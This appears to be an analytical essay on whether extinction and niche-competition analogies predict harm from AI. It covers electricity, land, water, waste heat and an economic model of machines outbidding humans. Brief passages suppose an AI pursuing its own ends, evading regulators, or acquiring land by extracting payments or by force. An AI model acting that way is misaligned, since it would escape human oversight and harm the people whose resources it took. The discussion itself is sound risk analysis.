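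Competition probably contributed to the loss of the Neanderthals, who were already thinly spread, but the evidence doesn't support a much firmer conclusion. *'News reports tweaked the science to speak to contemporary anxieties'* (Sahlins and Osborne, 2026) describes how theories of Neanderthal extinction have often reflected the fears of their own time. Fear of AI could easily influence how people use the case in the same way, which is a reason for caution.

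### Large mammals

The forum post *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* notes that large mammals disappeared soon after people reached new continents. In the Americas, people arrived as the climate was changing, but the animals had survived many similar changes without major losses. The post describes the lost species as direct or indirect competitors of humans. That description fits sabre-toothed cats, which hunted some of the same game, but not mammoths or giant ground sloths, which ate plants that people mostly could not eat.

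Hunting for food is the leading explanation for the species losses that followed human arrival, though researchers still argue about how much climate contributed. Hunting doesn't require a shared niche, and a hunter and its prey usually live in quite different ways.

Hunting can wipe out a large species even if hunters kill only a small share of it each year, because large animals breed slowly. Suppose a herd of 10,000 can grow by at most 2% a year and hunters kill 4% of it each year. The herd then shrinks by 2% a year. Half of it is gone after about 35 years, and fewer than ten animals are left after 350. The hunters might notice little change from one year to the next, but an archaeologist who can date bones only to the nearest few centuries would see what looked like a sudden collapse.

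The hunters also have to keep killing at that rate when the animals become rare. A predator that depends on one kind of prey can't do this, because it starves as the prey runs out, which gives the remaining prey a chance to recover. People could hunt mammoths to extinction partly because they did not need them. They could live on deer, fish and roots, and still kill a mammoth whenever they met one.

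Africa lost far fewer of its large animals. The usual explanation, which the forum post adopts, is that they had evolved alongside humans and had time to adapt as human hunters improved. Animals elsewhere met skilled hunters all at once.

### Farming, logging and disease

Orangutans are losing their forest to companies that clear it to plant oil palms. Both need the same land, even though orangutans use it for food such as wild figs and the companies use it to produce palm oil.

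Farming is the most widespread danger of this kind. Eyres, Ball and colleagues (2025), in *LIFE*, cite the Red List, the standard register of species at risk kept by the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), as showing that agriculture threatens 70% of land vertebrate species and logging 46%. Many species face both. Luedtke, Chanson and colleagues (2023), in *Ongoing declines for the world's amphibians in the face of emerging threats*, report that the Red List classes smaller shares as globally threatened: 40.7% of amphibians, 26.5% of mammals, 21.4% of reptiles and 12.9% of birds. The first figure therefore can't mean that 70% of all land vertebrate species are close to extinction.

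Eyres and colleagues rank changes in land use as the largest single threat to biodiversity on land, and expect it to remain so for at least the next few decades. They also call over-exploitation and invasive species extremely important, but worldwide maps of both are poor.

They assume that losing a given area of habitat does more harm the less habitat a species has left. To illustrate, they take a species' chance of surviving the next century to be the remaining fraction of its original habitat, raised to the power of 0.25. A drop from 100% to 90% of the original habitat then lowers that chance by less than three percentage points, while a drop from 20% to 10% lowers it by more than ten. The true relationship is unknown and probably differs between species.

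The ranking is different for amphibians. Luedtke and colleagues attribute 91% of the declines in amphibians' conservation status between 1980 and 2004 to disease and habitat loss. Of the declines since 2004, they attribute 39% to the effects of climate change and 37% to habitat loss. The main disease is chytridiomycosis, a fungal infection that the trade in live amphibians helped to spread. People who traded amphibians or burned coal altered wild frogs' surroundings as a side effect, without seeking anything the frogs needed, much as Duplakov's algae altered the surroundings of *Vorticella*.

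Species losses seldom have a single cause. *Circling the drain* (Dirzo, Ceballos and Ehrlich, 2022) describes rainforests in Veracruz, Mexico, where clearing leaves large animals less space and also lets poachers into places they could not reach before. The paper adds that species lists understate the damage, because they record slightly fewer than 700 vertebrate species as extinct or extinct in the wild over about 520 years, while far more local populations have vanished. So far, humans have usually displaced species without driving them extinct, as with gorillas.

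### Species that people carried with them

Introduced species make a useful comparison because newcomers that live in very different ways have reached similar islands. In the island-bird study by Tim Blackburn and colleagues that Freitas-Groff used, only the predators increased extinctions. Cats and goats both occupy different niches from seabirds, but cats caused extinctions because they ate the birds.

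Competition between similar species has a weaker record of causing extinctions. Catford, Bode and Tilman (2018) point out in *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* that most introduced species never become dominant or displace native ones. When prehistoric species spread to new continents on their own, competition caused few extinctions, if any.

Catford and colleagues explain this by a trade-off. A plant that puts more into seeds has less left for competing, so strong competitors spread slowly and weak ones survive by reaching empty ground first. A newcomer bound by the same trade-off takes a place among the others without removing any of them. Human help can free it from the trade-off. In simplified form, their equation for each species is

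change in p = (cp + h) × A − (m + T) × p.

Here p is the share of sites that the species holds, c is the rate at which it colonises new sites by itself, and h is the supply of seeds from outside, such as those that gardeners and farmers sow. A is the share of sites open to it, which are empty or held by weaker competitors. The death rate is m, and T is the rate at which stronger competitors take over its sites.

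In a simulation of 20 coexisting species, the tenth-strongest competitor, the newcomer, was given extra seed. Three of the ten weaker species died out when the extra seed (h) was set at 0.025, five at 0.05 and seven at 0.1. The nine stronger species were unaffected. Lowering the newcomer's death rate had a similar effect. A plant's death rate can fall when it leaves its diseases behind, and 473 European plant species that have settled in the United States carry on average 84% fewer fungi there than at home. Extinctions became more likely when something else, such as fire or trampling, was also harming the natives.

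These results come from a model, but real plant invasions can also be supplied with seed from outside. Mexican petunias from gardens in Florida wash into nearby floodplain forests, where they form dense stands that crowd out native plants. The petunia does so much damage partly because gardeners keep supplying it, which weakens the common argument that AI poses no threat because people have to build and maintain it. The comparison is limited because the gardeners are not the ones being displaced, and they would have a strong reason to stop planting if they were.

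### Species that did well out of humans

Dirzo and colleagues estimate that the world's vertebrates weighed about 300 million tons 11,000 years ago, nearly all of it wildlife, and 1,850 million tons in 2015. Domestic animals made up 76% of the 2015 total, people 23% and wildlife 1%, though the wildlife figure leaves out birds, amphibians and seals.

Cattle benefited from humans because people want their meat, milk and labour. Farmers feed them, keep wolves away and clear forest for pasture. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, got none of this help and died out in the seventeenth century. Dogs benefited by working with people, and the forum post on extinctions treats them as grounds for hope about AI. Wolves are almost the same animal as dogs, but people drove them out of much of their range because wolves killed livestock.

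Rats did well even though hardly anyone wanted them. They live in human buildings and eat human food, including what people spill or throw away, so their niche is closer to ours than that of most wild mammals. They also breed quickly and hide well, and centuries of traps and poison have not got rid of them. Orangutans share much less with people and have fared far worse. So niche overlap alone doesn't determine whether humans displace a species.

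### Which causes could apply to AI

The niche objection is right that some of these causes have no obvious counterpart in AI. AI has no reason to eat people, and a computer can't catch a human disease and pass it on. Someone could use AI to design a pathogen, but that would be an attack with a weapon, and past amphibian losses don't show how likely such an attack is. Hunting, predation and disease account for most of the lost megafauna and island birds and many of the lost amphibians, so a forecaster who applies those losses to AI without any discount is assuming causes that are absent.

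The objection affects the two figures about humans in Freitas-Groff's species class differently. The share of megafauna that vanished mainly reflects hunting, so the objection weakens that figure considerably. The share of living mammals under threat reflects farming and logging much more, and these depend on whether someone powerful wants the same land, or damages it while doing something else, rather than on the intruder's biology.

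People have also killed animals that were in their way. Tasmania's government paid bounties on the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, because farmers blamed it for killing sheep. An AI system that treated people as an obstacle would have the same kind of reason to kill them, even though it doesn't need food. Whether any system would see people that way depends on its goals, which we can't learn from the ecological record.

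The reader who told Freitas-Groff that people facing AI are more like Neanderthals than mammoths also questioned him about climate. The reader recalled that some scholars had blamed climate for the megafauna losses too, an explanation that has since lost credibility. Freitas-Groff replied that most other human species died out much earlier than the megafauna, so the case for blaming humans might not extend to them. He also didn't count species that disappeared by interbreeding with *Homo sapiens*, which AI can't do.

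Neither the Neanderthals nor the mammoths are a very good match. AI doesn't eat people or their food, whereas *Homo sapiens* ate mammoths and the game that Neanderthals lived on. The orangutan is a better comparison, because palm-oil companies bear it no ill will but want its land for another use. Unlike orangutans, however, people built what might displace them, supply its electricity and can vote to shut it down.

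## What AI systems and people both need

Svedic makes the niche objection more concrete by comparing the habitats of humans and computers in terms of materials, energy, temperature, pressure and land. Human bodies are mostly water and carbon compounds and need food and oxygen, while computers are made of silicon, metal and plastic and need electricity. A computer can work in a vacuum, which would kill a person within minutes.

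These contrasts are real, but we can't tell from them what either side might run short of. Temperature and pressure are conditions, which nobody uses up by living in them. Energy, materials and land are resources, so whatever one user takes may leave less for another.

### Temperature and pressure

Data centres currently operate in indoor conditions that most people would find pleasant. *The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre* (Korecki and Carissimo, 2026) describes the data centre as if it were an organism, and gives its best indoor conditions as 18 to 27°C with 40% to 60% humidity. The best outdoor site is cold, which makes cooling cheap, and sunny, which suits solar panels. But chips run much hotter than a human body, and engineers could build machines for places where nobody can live.

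Svedic is right on this point, because nobody competes for air pressure. But the machines' wide tolerance does not protect the people around them. Machines that worked well at 60°C, or without oxygen, would lose little if their surroundings became too hot or too foul for people, and they could keep operating without preventing it. Duplakov's algae were in a similar position, since they did not need the current they blocked.

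### Electricity

An adult at rest gives off about 100 watts of heat, so the world's roughly 8.3 billion people run on about 0.83 terawatts (TW, a trillion watts). The world's use of fuel and electricity, which does not include food, averages roughly 20 TW. People therefore use about 24 times as much energy outside their bodies as inside them, to heat homes, move goods, and make steel and fertiliser. Comparing the food people eat with the electricity AI uses leaves out all of this energy, including the electricity that patients on ventilators need to stay alive.

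Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was 1.7% of world electricity use, which the agency's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* puts at 28,600 TWh for the year. Data centres therefore drew an average of 55 gigawatts (GW, a billion watts), about a fifteenth of the power that all human bodies together run on. These figures cover all data centres, including those that handle email, banking and video.

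In April 2026 the IEA expected data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. In November its *World Energy Outlook* raised the figure to roughly 1,000 TWh, as Euronews reported in *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The later figure comes from a scenario that includes firmly developed government policies, even those not yet in force, but excludes pledges, as Evans explains in *IEA* (2026).

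The IEA estimates that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, and that a simple text query now typically uses less electricity than a television running for the same time. Generating a video, or having an AI agent work through a long task, can use hundreds or thousands of times more. Because demand has grown faster than energy per task has fallen, total electricity use still rose in 2025, by 17% across all data centres and by 50% in those built mainly for AI.

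The strain on power supplies is also greater in some places than world averages suggest. The Chinese finance site 金融界, in *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), reports the IEA's finding that fewer than 100 large AI projects together need 50 GW, about the peak demand of the United Kingdom. In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would together need more power than the whole local grid now supplies at its peak, though the IEA does not expect developers to build them all.

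AI could also save energy. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses, such as tuning industrial processes, could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3% of the energy that final users consume. That is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times what the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030. The competition coefficient for energy as a whole might therefore be negative, meaning that AI leaves people with more energy. But AI already uses electricity, while these savings depend on companies adopting the technology widely. The IEA also expects any economic growth due to AI to raise energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035.

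Richards and colleagues also argued that AI's emissions are small, and this still holds. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports a steep rise, but the IEA projected in April that data centres would cause only about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions in 2035.

### Whether data centres have raised other people's bills

A large new customer can raise or lower the price of electricity. The IEA explains that when a grid has power stations to spare, steady extra demand can lower the price by spreading fixed costs over more units of electricity. When a grid has little spare capacity, somebody has to pay for new power stations and lines, which can raise the price. Companies can build a data centre faster than a utility can build power stations or lines, and it is hard to predict how much power the data centre will use.

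PJM Interconnection, a grid with little spare capacity, runs the wholesale electricity market for about 66 million people in the eastern United States. Its territory includes northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres. PJM holds auctions in which power station owners promise to have their stations available in a future year. All the winning owners get the same price, set by the most expensive station that PJM needs.

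A small increase in demand from data centres can sharply raise what households pay for capacity. Suppose existing customers need 100 units and power stations offer 100 at $1 each, so the customers pay $100. Data centres then add 5 units of demand, and the next stations charge $2. The price becomes $2 for all 105 units. The existing customers now pay $200 for the same capacity, while the data centres, which use less than 5% of the total, pay $10.

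Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that watches PJM's market, attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four capacity auctions to data centres (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). That is roughly $30 billion, or about $450 per resident over four years, though shops and factories pay part of it.

Capacity is only one part of the cost of power. Howland's *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (2026) puts the grid's total wholesale costs at $56.7 billion for the year to late August, up 46%. That is an increase of about $18 billion. Taken at face value, the data centres' 9% comes to about $5 billion, so most of the rise seems to have had other causes.

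High prices have so far brought little new supply to PJM, although they should encourage it. Prices in the July 2026 auction hit the legal cap and the shortfall in reserves still grew, according to Howland's *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (2026). Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy took the result as proof that the system neither brings new power stations online nor persuades customers to use less at busy times. PJM thinks data-centre demand could grow by 70 GW by 2038. It has proposed another auction to fill the gap, but Howland's *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (2026) notes that the plan relies on the states to protect households from the costs.

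Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, accept that power bills in the region rose by about 20%, but they mainly blame PJM rather than the data centres. They rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimate that errors in it will have cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data on power stations and data centres.

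The two explanations are compatible. In the example above, a faulty model that made PJM buy 107 units instead of 105 would add to the cost, but PJM would not have needed the expensive stations at all without the new demand. The $12 billion and the $30 billion cover different periods, so we can't simply subtract one from the other, but the first would not account for all of the second. The market monitor itself objects to the way PJM counts data centres. Howland's *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (2026) reports that the monitor joined consumer advocates in asking PJM to postpone its December auction until it takes data centres out of the demand forecast, warning that households could otherwise face billions in unnecessary costs.

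So in at least one large grid, AI and related industries have left other electricity users worse off by raising their bills. Higher bills are a hardship for poor households, but far less serious than the loss of a forest is for an orangutan. The effect may also not be general, since bills could fall on a grid with spare capacity.

### Land and water

Data centres take up very little land. Even at a generous five square kilometres per gigawatt, all the world's data centres would fit into about 275 square kilometres, less than a fifth of Greater London. Powering them can take much more land. A solar farm in a sunny place yields about 10 watts per square metre of ground, averaged over day and night, so running every data centre on solar power would have taken about 5,500 square kilometres in 2025 and would take about 11,000, the size of Jamaica, by 2030. Farms cover about 48 million square kilometres,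 over 4,000 times the 2030 figure.

Bardi still expects a contest over land between solar panels and crops, and warns that people could be "paneled out". There is some support for this in the very long run. Covering all farmland with panels would yield about 480 TW, roughly 8,700 times what data centres use now. If their demand kept growing at about 14% a year, the rate implied by the IEA's projection to 2030, it would reach 480 TW in 67 years, but few industries grow that fast for even two decades.

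Bardi also sees a natural boundary between AIs and people, like the tree line on a mountain. Solar panels do best in deserts, where few people live, and badly in rainforests, in monsoon regions and at high latitudes. He estimates that 30% to 40% of the world's ice-free land is poor for panels but decent for people. This would protect people only while better sites remained. Farmers also began with the best soil and moved on to hillsides and marshes once it was taken. Bardi grants that AIs could put panels in the poorer regions, but thinks a shortage of minerals would make them concentrate on the sunniest places, including orbit.

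Some of the exchange is already visible locally. Korecki and Carissimo point to cornfields in Virginia that are turning into what they call "datafields".

Water follows a similar pattern. Many data centres cool their servers by evaporating water, and each litre that evaporates carries off about 2.4 million joules. Removing all the heat from the 485 TWh this way would have evaporated about 730 billion litres in 2025. Farms draw nearly 4,000 times as much from rivers and wells. But water is expensive to move, so the local supply matters most. A one-gigawatt site cooled entirely by evaporation would lose about 36 million litres a day, as much as 240,000 people use at home if each uses 150 litres. That could be a serious problem in a dry region. Operators can avoid this loss by cooling with air or in closed loops, but these methods usually use more electricity.

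### Materials, chips and grid equipment

Svedic's contrast in materials holds for bodies, since nobody needs gallium to stay alive and a processor contains no protein, but not for the things people make. Bardi lists copper, gold, tin, tantalum, gallium, germanium and neodymium among the metals that AI hardware requires, and people use the same metals in phones, cars, hospital scanners and house wiring. He expects AIs to mine the metals people have left in the ground, so that future humans would live mainly by recycling. But use doesn't destroy metals as it does fuel, and higher prices make poorer ores worth mining. The more immediate difficulty, according to the IEA, is that some inputs for power electronics come from a few producers, notably in China.

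Finished components are in much shorter supply than raw materials. The IEA reports a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked chips that sit beside an AI processor, and expects it to last at least until the end of 2027. Chipmakers produce this memory with much of the same equipment that they use for laptop and phone memory, so until they build new factories, making more of it will leave them able to make less memory for laptops and phones.

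Other bottlenecks are outside the computer industry. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines, along with memory and advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit. Towns also need transformers, for example to electrify their buses.

Some American developers try to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power from gas. This moves the competition to the market for gas turbines, where orders rose by 70% in 2025. The IEA calculates that a data centre off the grid needs 30% to 70% more generating equipment than its demand would suggest, because its load varies and it must avoid outages.

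Of everything on Svedic's list, manufactured goods are currently the clearest case of AI systems and people needing the same scarce things. Their supply is also the easiest to increase. The IEA kept its projection for 2030 close to the previous year's despite booming investment, because the bottlenecks also hold back data centres. A memory shortage limits how many AI systems can run without limiting how many people can live.

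### Who is competing with whom

When a family in Ohio pays more for electricity because of a new data centre, the family has lost out to other people. A company wanted the power because customers pay for what its AI does, or because investors expect them to. The AI system itself wanted and received nothing. All the figures above reflect this kind of competition between people, and they would be much the same if the data centres were aluminium smelters. Korecki and Carissimo take the comparison with living things further than most, but they still find that the data centre acts "without desire of its own" and cannot reproduce without people.

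Electricity bills are no evidence that any AI system acquires electricity or hardware for its own ends. Whether one does matters because it affects what can stop the growth. At present, people can stop it by losing interest. The largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA warns that the pace of construction depends on financial markets and expected returns. Regulators can change the price, and local communities have blocked projects. A system pursuing its own ends would not stop because of disappointing returns to shareholders, and it might try to evade regulators.

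But a kilowatt-hour that goes to a server is unavailable to everyone else, whoever sent it there. The present figures therefore show that AI has needs that overlap with human needs, but not whether those needs will ever escape human control.

### The heat limit

If engineers ended the shortage of energy, perhaps with cheap fusion power, people and AI systems would no longer compete for electricity, but heat would still limit how much energy they could use. Practically all the energy used on Earth ends up as heat. A computer turns its electricity into heat almost at once, and a car turns its energy into heat through its engine, brakes and tyres. The planet can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more.

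In *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), the astrophysicists Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam modeled a technological species whose energy use grows by about 1% a year on an Earth-like planet. They found that waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years of the start of that growth, and that the planet would eventually lose its liquid water. They found this whether the energy came from the planet itself, such as from nuclear fuel, or from its star.

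A rough version of the calculation needs only a few numbers. Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface. Human energy use of 20 TW, spread over the same surface, adds 0.04 watts. The heat that a planet radiates from each square metre is

F = σT⁴,

where T is its temperature as seen from space, in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), and σ is a constant of nature. At 240 watts, T is 255 kelvins. The ground is about 33 degrees warmer, because of the greenhouse effect. If waste heat grew until it matched the sunlight, the planet would have to radiate 480 watts, and T would rise to 303 kelvins. That is 48 degrees of warming, before counting the extra water vapour that would trap still more heat.

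Much less than this would do harm. At 1% of absorbed sunlight, waste heat would come to 2.4 watts per square metre, which is somewhat less than the net heating effect of all human influences on the climate today. The time it takes to get there depends on the growth rate:

| Growth in energy use per year | Waste heat reaches 1% of absorbed sunlight | Waste heat equals absorbed sunlight |
|---|---|---|
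| 1% | after about 410 years | after about 880 years |
| 3% | after about 140 years | after about 295 years |
| 10% | after about 43 years | after about 91 years |

Solar panels on the ground are a partial exception, since much of the light they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway. They add heat only to the extent that they are darker than what they cover. But Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it, so covering it with dark panels would still warm it a great deal, and land would run short long before that.

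The heat limit hardly matters for a forecast that ends in 2070, like Freitas-Groff's, unless AI greatly speeds up the growth of energy use. World energy use has recently grown by 1% to 2% a year, and at that rate waste heat will still be trivial in 2070. If energy use grew by 10% a year, waste heat would by then rival today's human influence on the climate. An economy in which machines built more machines might grow that fast.

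Over longer periods, the limit on waste heat undermines the idea that plentiful energy would prevent conflict. Even if a population of machines left every field and power line to people, its waste heat could make the planet too hot for humans, much as alcohol limited the growth of Gause's yeasts. The heat would also make the machines' own cooling more expensive, but people would reach their limit first.

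### The resources compared

| Resource | Do AI systems and people both need it? | Is it limiting now? | Would it be limiting under large growth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Yes | In tight grids such as PJM's, where it raises prices; not worldwide | Yes, unless supply keeps pace |
| Land | Yes, AI mainly for its power supply | No, except near some sites | Yes, once solar panels spread beyond the deserts |
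| Fresh water | Yes, where operators cool by evaporation | Only in some dry places | Locally; other cooling methods need more electricity |
| Minerals | Human bodies need few of the same ones, human industry needs most of them | A few, where there are few producers | Probably, for ores that are cheap to mine |
| Memory chips, transformers and turbines | Yes, through the things people make | Yes, for AI companies and for other buyers | Depends on how fast factories expand |
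| Capacity to shed heat | Yes, and people tolerate less warming | No | Yes, even if energy is plentiful |
| Air pressure and oxygen | Only people need them | No | No competition, but machines could spoil the air without harming themselves |

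## Who gets the land and energy in a shared economy

People and data centres both need electricity and land. In a market, scarce resources go to whoever pays most for them, and their owners collect the payment. The economist Anton Korinek (2018) set out a model in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* in which machines can drive humans to extinction just by outbidding them. In the same model, equally capable machines can also let far more humans live, depending on who owns the land.

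### Humans and machines as two populations

Economists normally treat humans as agents who consume and machines as objects that people invest in. Korinek instead treats both as populations that absorb resources, supply labour, and grow or shrink. The resources absorbed are everything used to maintain, improve or multiply a population, such as food and housing for humans, or electricity and new chips for machines. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* quotes him as saying that food and electricity have the same basic economic function.

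How fast a population grows depends on how much each member absorbs:

next period's number = G(x) × this period's number,

where x is absorption per member. Subsistence absorption is the value of x at which G equals 1, so that numbers hold steady. If members absorb less than this, the population shrinks. Among machines, that would mean chips failing faster than anyone replaces them.

The model also contains a fixed factor, something production requires but investment can't increase, such as land or a limited supply of energy. As the workforce grows, each extra worker has less land to work with and adds less to output. Competitive employers pay workers what one more worker would add, so wages fall too, whether the extra workers are humans or machines.

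According to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), land was scarce for most of human history, people multiplied until they earned just enough to survive, and the economy could easily do without any one of them. Thomas Malthus described this pattern in 1798. The Industrial Revolution then made labour the scarce factor, and wages rose as output grew roughly 20-fold. AI could end that scarcity, because a company could add labour by building another server farm.

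### The long-run result

Korinek supposes that machines keep getting more productive. Human wages and human numbers then tend to zero, unless at least one of these conditions holds:

- People keep ownership of the fixed factors, and AI has no property rights.
- None of the fixed factors needed to make what humans consume is of any value to machines.
- Human labour is essential for making something that machines can't do without.

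The condition about worthless factors is the niche objection in economic terms. It holds only if people have no use for anything that machines use. Machines already use land and energy, which people also need, so the condition fails even if the two populations share no other needs.

The condition about essential labour holds only while machines depend on people, as they do today for building and repairing hardware. Human labour can be useful to machines without being essential, so the condition no longer protects anyone once machines can do every job themselves, even badly.

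That leaves ownership.

### A worked example

In his simplest case, Korinek uses the production function

Y = T^α × (AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)^(1−α).

Y is output, T is land, and α is the share of output that goes to landowners as rent. Lₕ and Lₘ are the numbers of humans and machines, and Aₕ and Aₘ are their productivities. The sum in brackets, E, is all the labour in the economy.

Let T be 1 and α be 0.5, so output is √E. Let human productivity and human subsistence both be 1. Let machine productivity be ten times machine subsistence, so sustaining a unit of machine labour takes 0.1. The wage for a unit of labour is what one more unit would add to output, 0.5/√E. Half of output goes to wages and half to rent.

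Without machines, a population of n humans produces √n and needs n to maintain itself, so it holds steady when n is 1. Half of each person's income comes from wages and half from rent.

**Machines work, and people own the land.** The machines' only income is wages, so they multiply until the wage falls to their upkeep of 0.1. The wage is 0.5/√E, where E is total labour, so it reaches 0.1 when E is 25 and output is 5. Each human also earns 0.1 for their labour, a tenth of what they need, but humans together collect 2.5 in rent. The human population, n, is stable when 0.1n + 2.5 = n, which gives n = 2.5/0.9, or about 2.8.

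**Machines own the land.** Now the machines can spend the rent on more machines. With no humans left, they multiply until their upkeep uses up all output. This happens when 0.1E = √E, so total labour E is 100 and output is 10. A human looking for work in this economy would earn 0.5/10, or 0.05, which is a twentieth of subsistence, so no human population can last.

The machines have the same needs and abilities in both cases, but they help people in one and exclude them in the other. In the competition equations, this means their effect on people changes sign. Knowing what AI needs is therefore not enough to predict how it will affect people.

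The ownership condition requires AI to have no property rights at all. In this example, people could survive with much less than that, as long as their share of the land stayed fixed:

| Share of land that people own | Total output | Human wage | Humans the economy supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Half | 7.6 | 0.07 | 2.0 |
| About a fifth | 9 | 0.06 | 1.0 |
| None | 10 | 0.05 | 0 |

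If people had a fifth of the land, the human population could be as large as it was before the machines came. But output rises as people lose their land, because the machines spend their rental income on more machines, which cost little to maintain. A government that tracked only economic growth would not notice that people were losing out.

Korinek calls it a fallacy to think that the economy needs human customers to buy what machines make. In the last row of the table, the machines produce for one another, and the economy is at its largest.

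Machines that are more productive than people aren't always good for human landowners either. In this example, machines raise the number of people the land can support only if they are more than twice as productive as people per unit of upkeep. At one and a half times, they would use up more than they added.

The example has two weaknesses. People in rich countries no longer have as many children as they can feed, so 2.8 is the population the economy could support, not a prediction. If the population stayed at 1, each person would receive 2.6 times subsistence. The example also treats people as one owner. Someone with no land would have only the wage of 0.1 and could starve even if landlords were very rich. Human ownership protects people in general only if nearly everyone gets an income from it, through property, taxes or charity.

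### How people could lose the land

People own all the land now, so AI systems would have to acquire it. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) suggests that AI could accumulate property through the market by being more productive or more patient than people. It could also bypass the market by using superior intelligence to extract payments, or by using force. His example is the computer virus, which takes over computing resources without buying them or being conscious.

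Selling land is the least dramatic route. In the worked example, the arrival of the machines raises total rent from 0.5 to 2.5, so landowners could get a high price and might choose to sell. A family that sold its land and spent the money would leave its children with only a wage. Korinek proposes a "human reservation", where people would hold property under restricted rights. He also suggests paying everyone a regular subsistence income and steering technology in a direction that leaves people better off.

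He regards large technology companies as early versions of such agents, because they absorb and accumulate a great deal while their shareholders have little control. Companies can own land, so an AI that ran a company could control land without any change in the law. But the comparison proves little about the present, because shareholders still own the profits and human managers decide what to buy.

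### What happened to the draft horse

Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, gives horses and people as the first example of two populations in his model. Both benefited from living together for centuries, until tractors made horses useless on farms. He quotes the economist Wassily Leontief, who predicted in 1983 that human labour would lose its importance in the same way.

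The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and had fallen to about 3 million by 1960, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). A full-grown farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. In 1915, feeding horses and mules on and off farms took about 93 million acres of cropland, an area larger than Germany. By 1960 it took only 5 million. Most of the pasture they had grazed went to cattle.

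Tractors ran on fuel rather than oats, but they took over the work that had made it worthwhile to grow oats for horses. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) cites a study from the American South in which using a tractor instead of mules cut operating costs by up to half for some jobs. Farmers then had better uses for the land. Olmstead and Rhode's *Cropland-acreage harvested and indexes of cropland use and production per acre* shows that they harvested almost the same total area in 1960 as in 1910. The area used for horse feed fell by 83 million acres, while the area used for other domestic crops grew by 55 million and the area used for exports grew by 27 million.

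The replacement of horses by tractors is a serious problem for the niche objection. A tractor shares a horse's niche only in Elton's sense of a niche as an occupation. Tractors don't eat what horses eat, but horses still lost their food supply because the people who owned the food no longer had a reason to give it to them.

Tractors and horses worked side by side for a long time. Early tractors could plough but couldn't weed between rows of crops, so farmers kept horses for that. Olmstead and Rhode found that about four-fifths of the farms with tractors in 1940 still had horses or mules. A farmer in the 1920s could reasonably have concluded that the machines complemented the animals.

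The decline in horses and mules did not require mass slaughter, since farmers could stop breeding replacements. By Csorba's figures, the number slaughtered for animal food in 1940 was only 6% of the number that disappeared from farms, though that share averaged about 40% from 1948 to 1958. A human population could also shrink without famine if housing and education became so expensive that people had few children.

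The U.S. horse population later recovered. Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, gives an industry estimate of 9.2 million horses in 2003, most of them kept for recreation. Their numbers rose because people enjoy riding and keeping them, so even the recovery depended on what people wanted.

Horses owned nothing, so the analogy fails on the point that matters most in the model. A horse with secure title to three acres could have kept eating after its labour became worthless. Horses also had no vote and no say in whether anyone built tractors. The analogy fits people who have only their labour to sell, but it is a poor fit for people who own land or can tax landowners.

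### Comparative advantage

Many economists reply that trade will protect people even if AI is better at everything. They rely on David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, by which two parties can both gain from trade if each concentrates on the work that requires it to give up the least other production.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or deliver 10 parcels, while a person can write one report or deliver one parcel. The machine gives up ten reports for each parcel it delivers, and the person gives up only one, so the person should deliver parcels and leave the reports to the machine. If an hour of machine time costs $1, a machine can deliver a parcel for 10 cents, and nobody will pay a person more than that. The person can therefore earn up to 10 cents an hour, which is a gain from trade because it is ten times what they would get for writing reports, but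 it is not enough to live on.

In *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, Pethokoukis (2022) put this objection to Korinek, who replied that under the theory of comparative advantage both sides can benefit from an exchange, but the terms may not be good enough for both to make a living. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that no economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them.

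The result in the parcel example depends on machine time staying cheap. If the world had only a few machines and needed all of them for reports, an hour of machine time might cost $100, and a person could charge up to $10 a parcel. *What about the horses* argues that accounts of comparative advantage usually assume a fixed number of workers, whereas factories can build more engines whenever engines are even slightly better than horses.

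Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more hopeful about wages. He assumes that AGI can do any job with enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. A person's wage then can't exceed the value of the computing it would take to do the same work. In his model, wages stay positive because human work frees up computing power for other uses. They are on average higher than before AGI, although labour's share of total income falls towards zero.

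His model has no fixed stock of land, so each extra unit of computing adds as much to output as the one before, and the human wage can settle at a stable value. If the model included a fixed factor such as land, the computing that a worker saves would become worth less and less, and the wage would fall with it.

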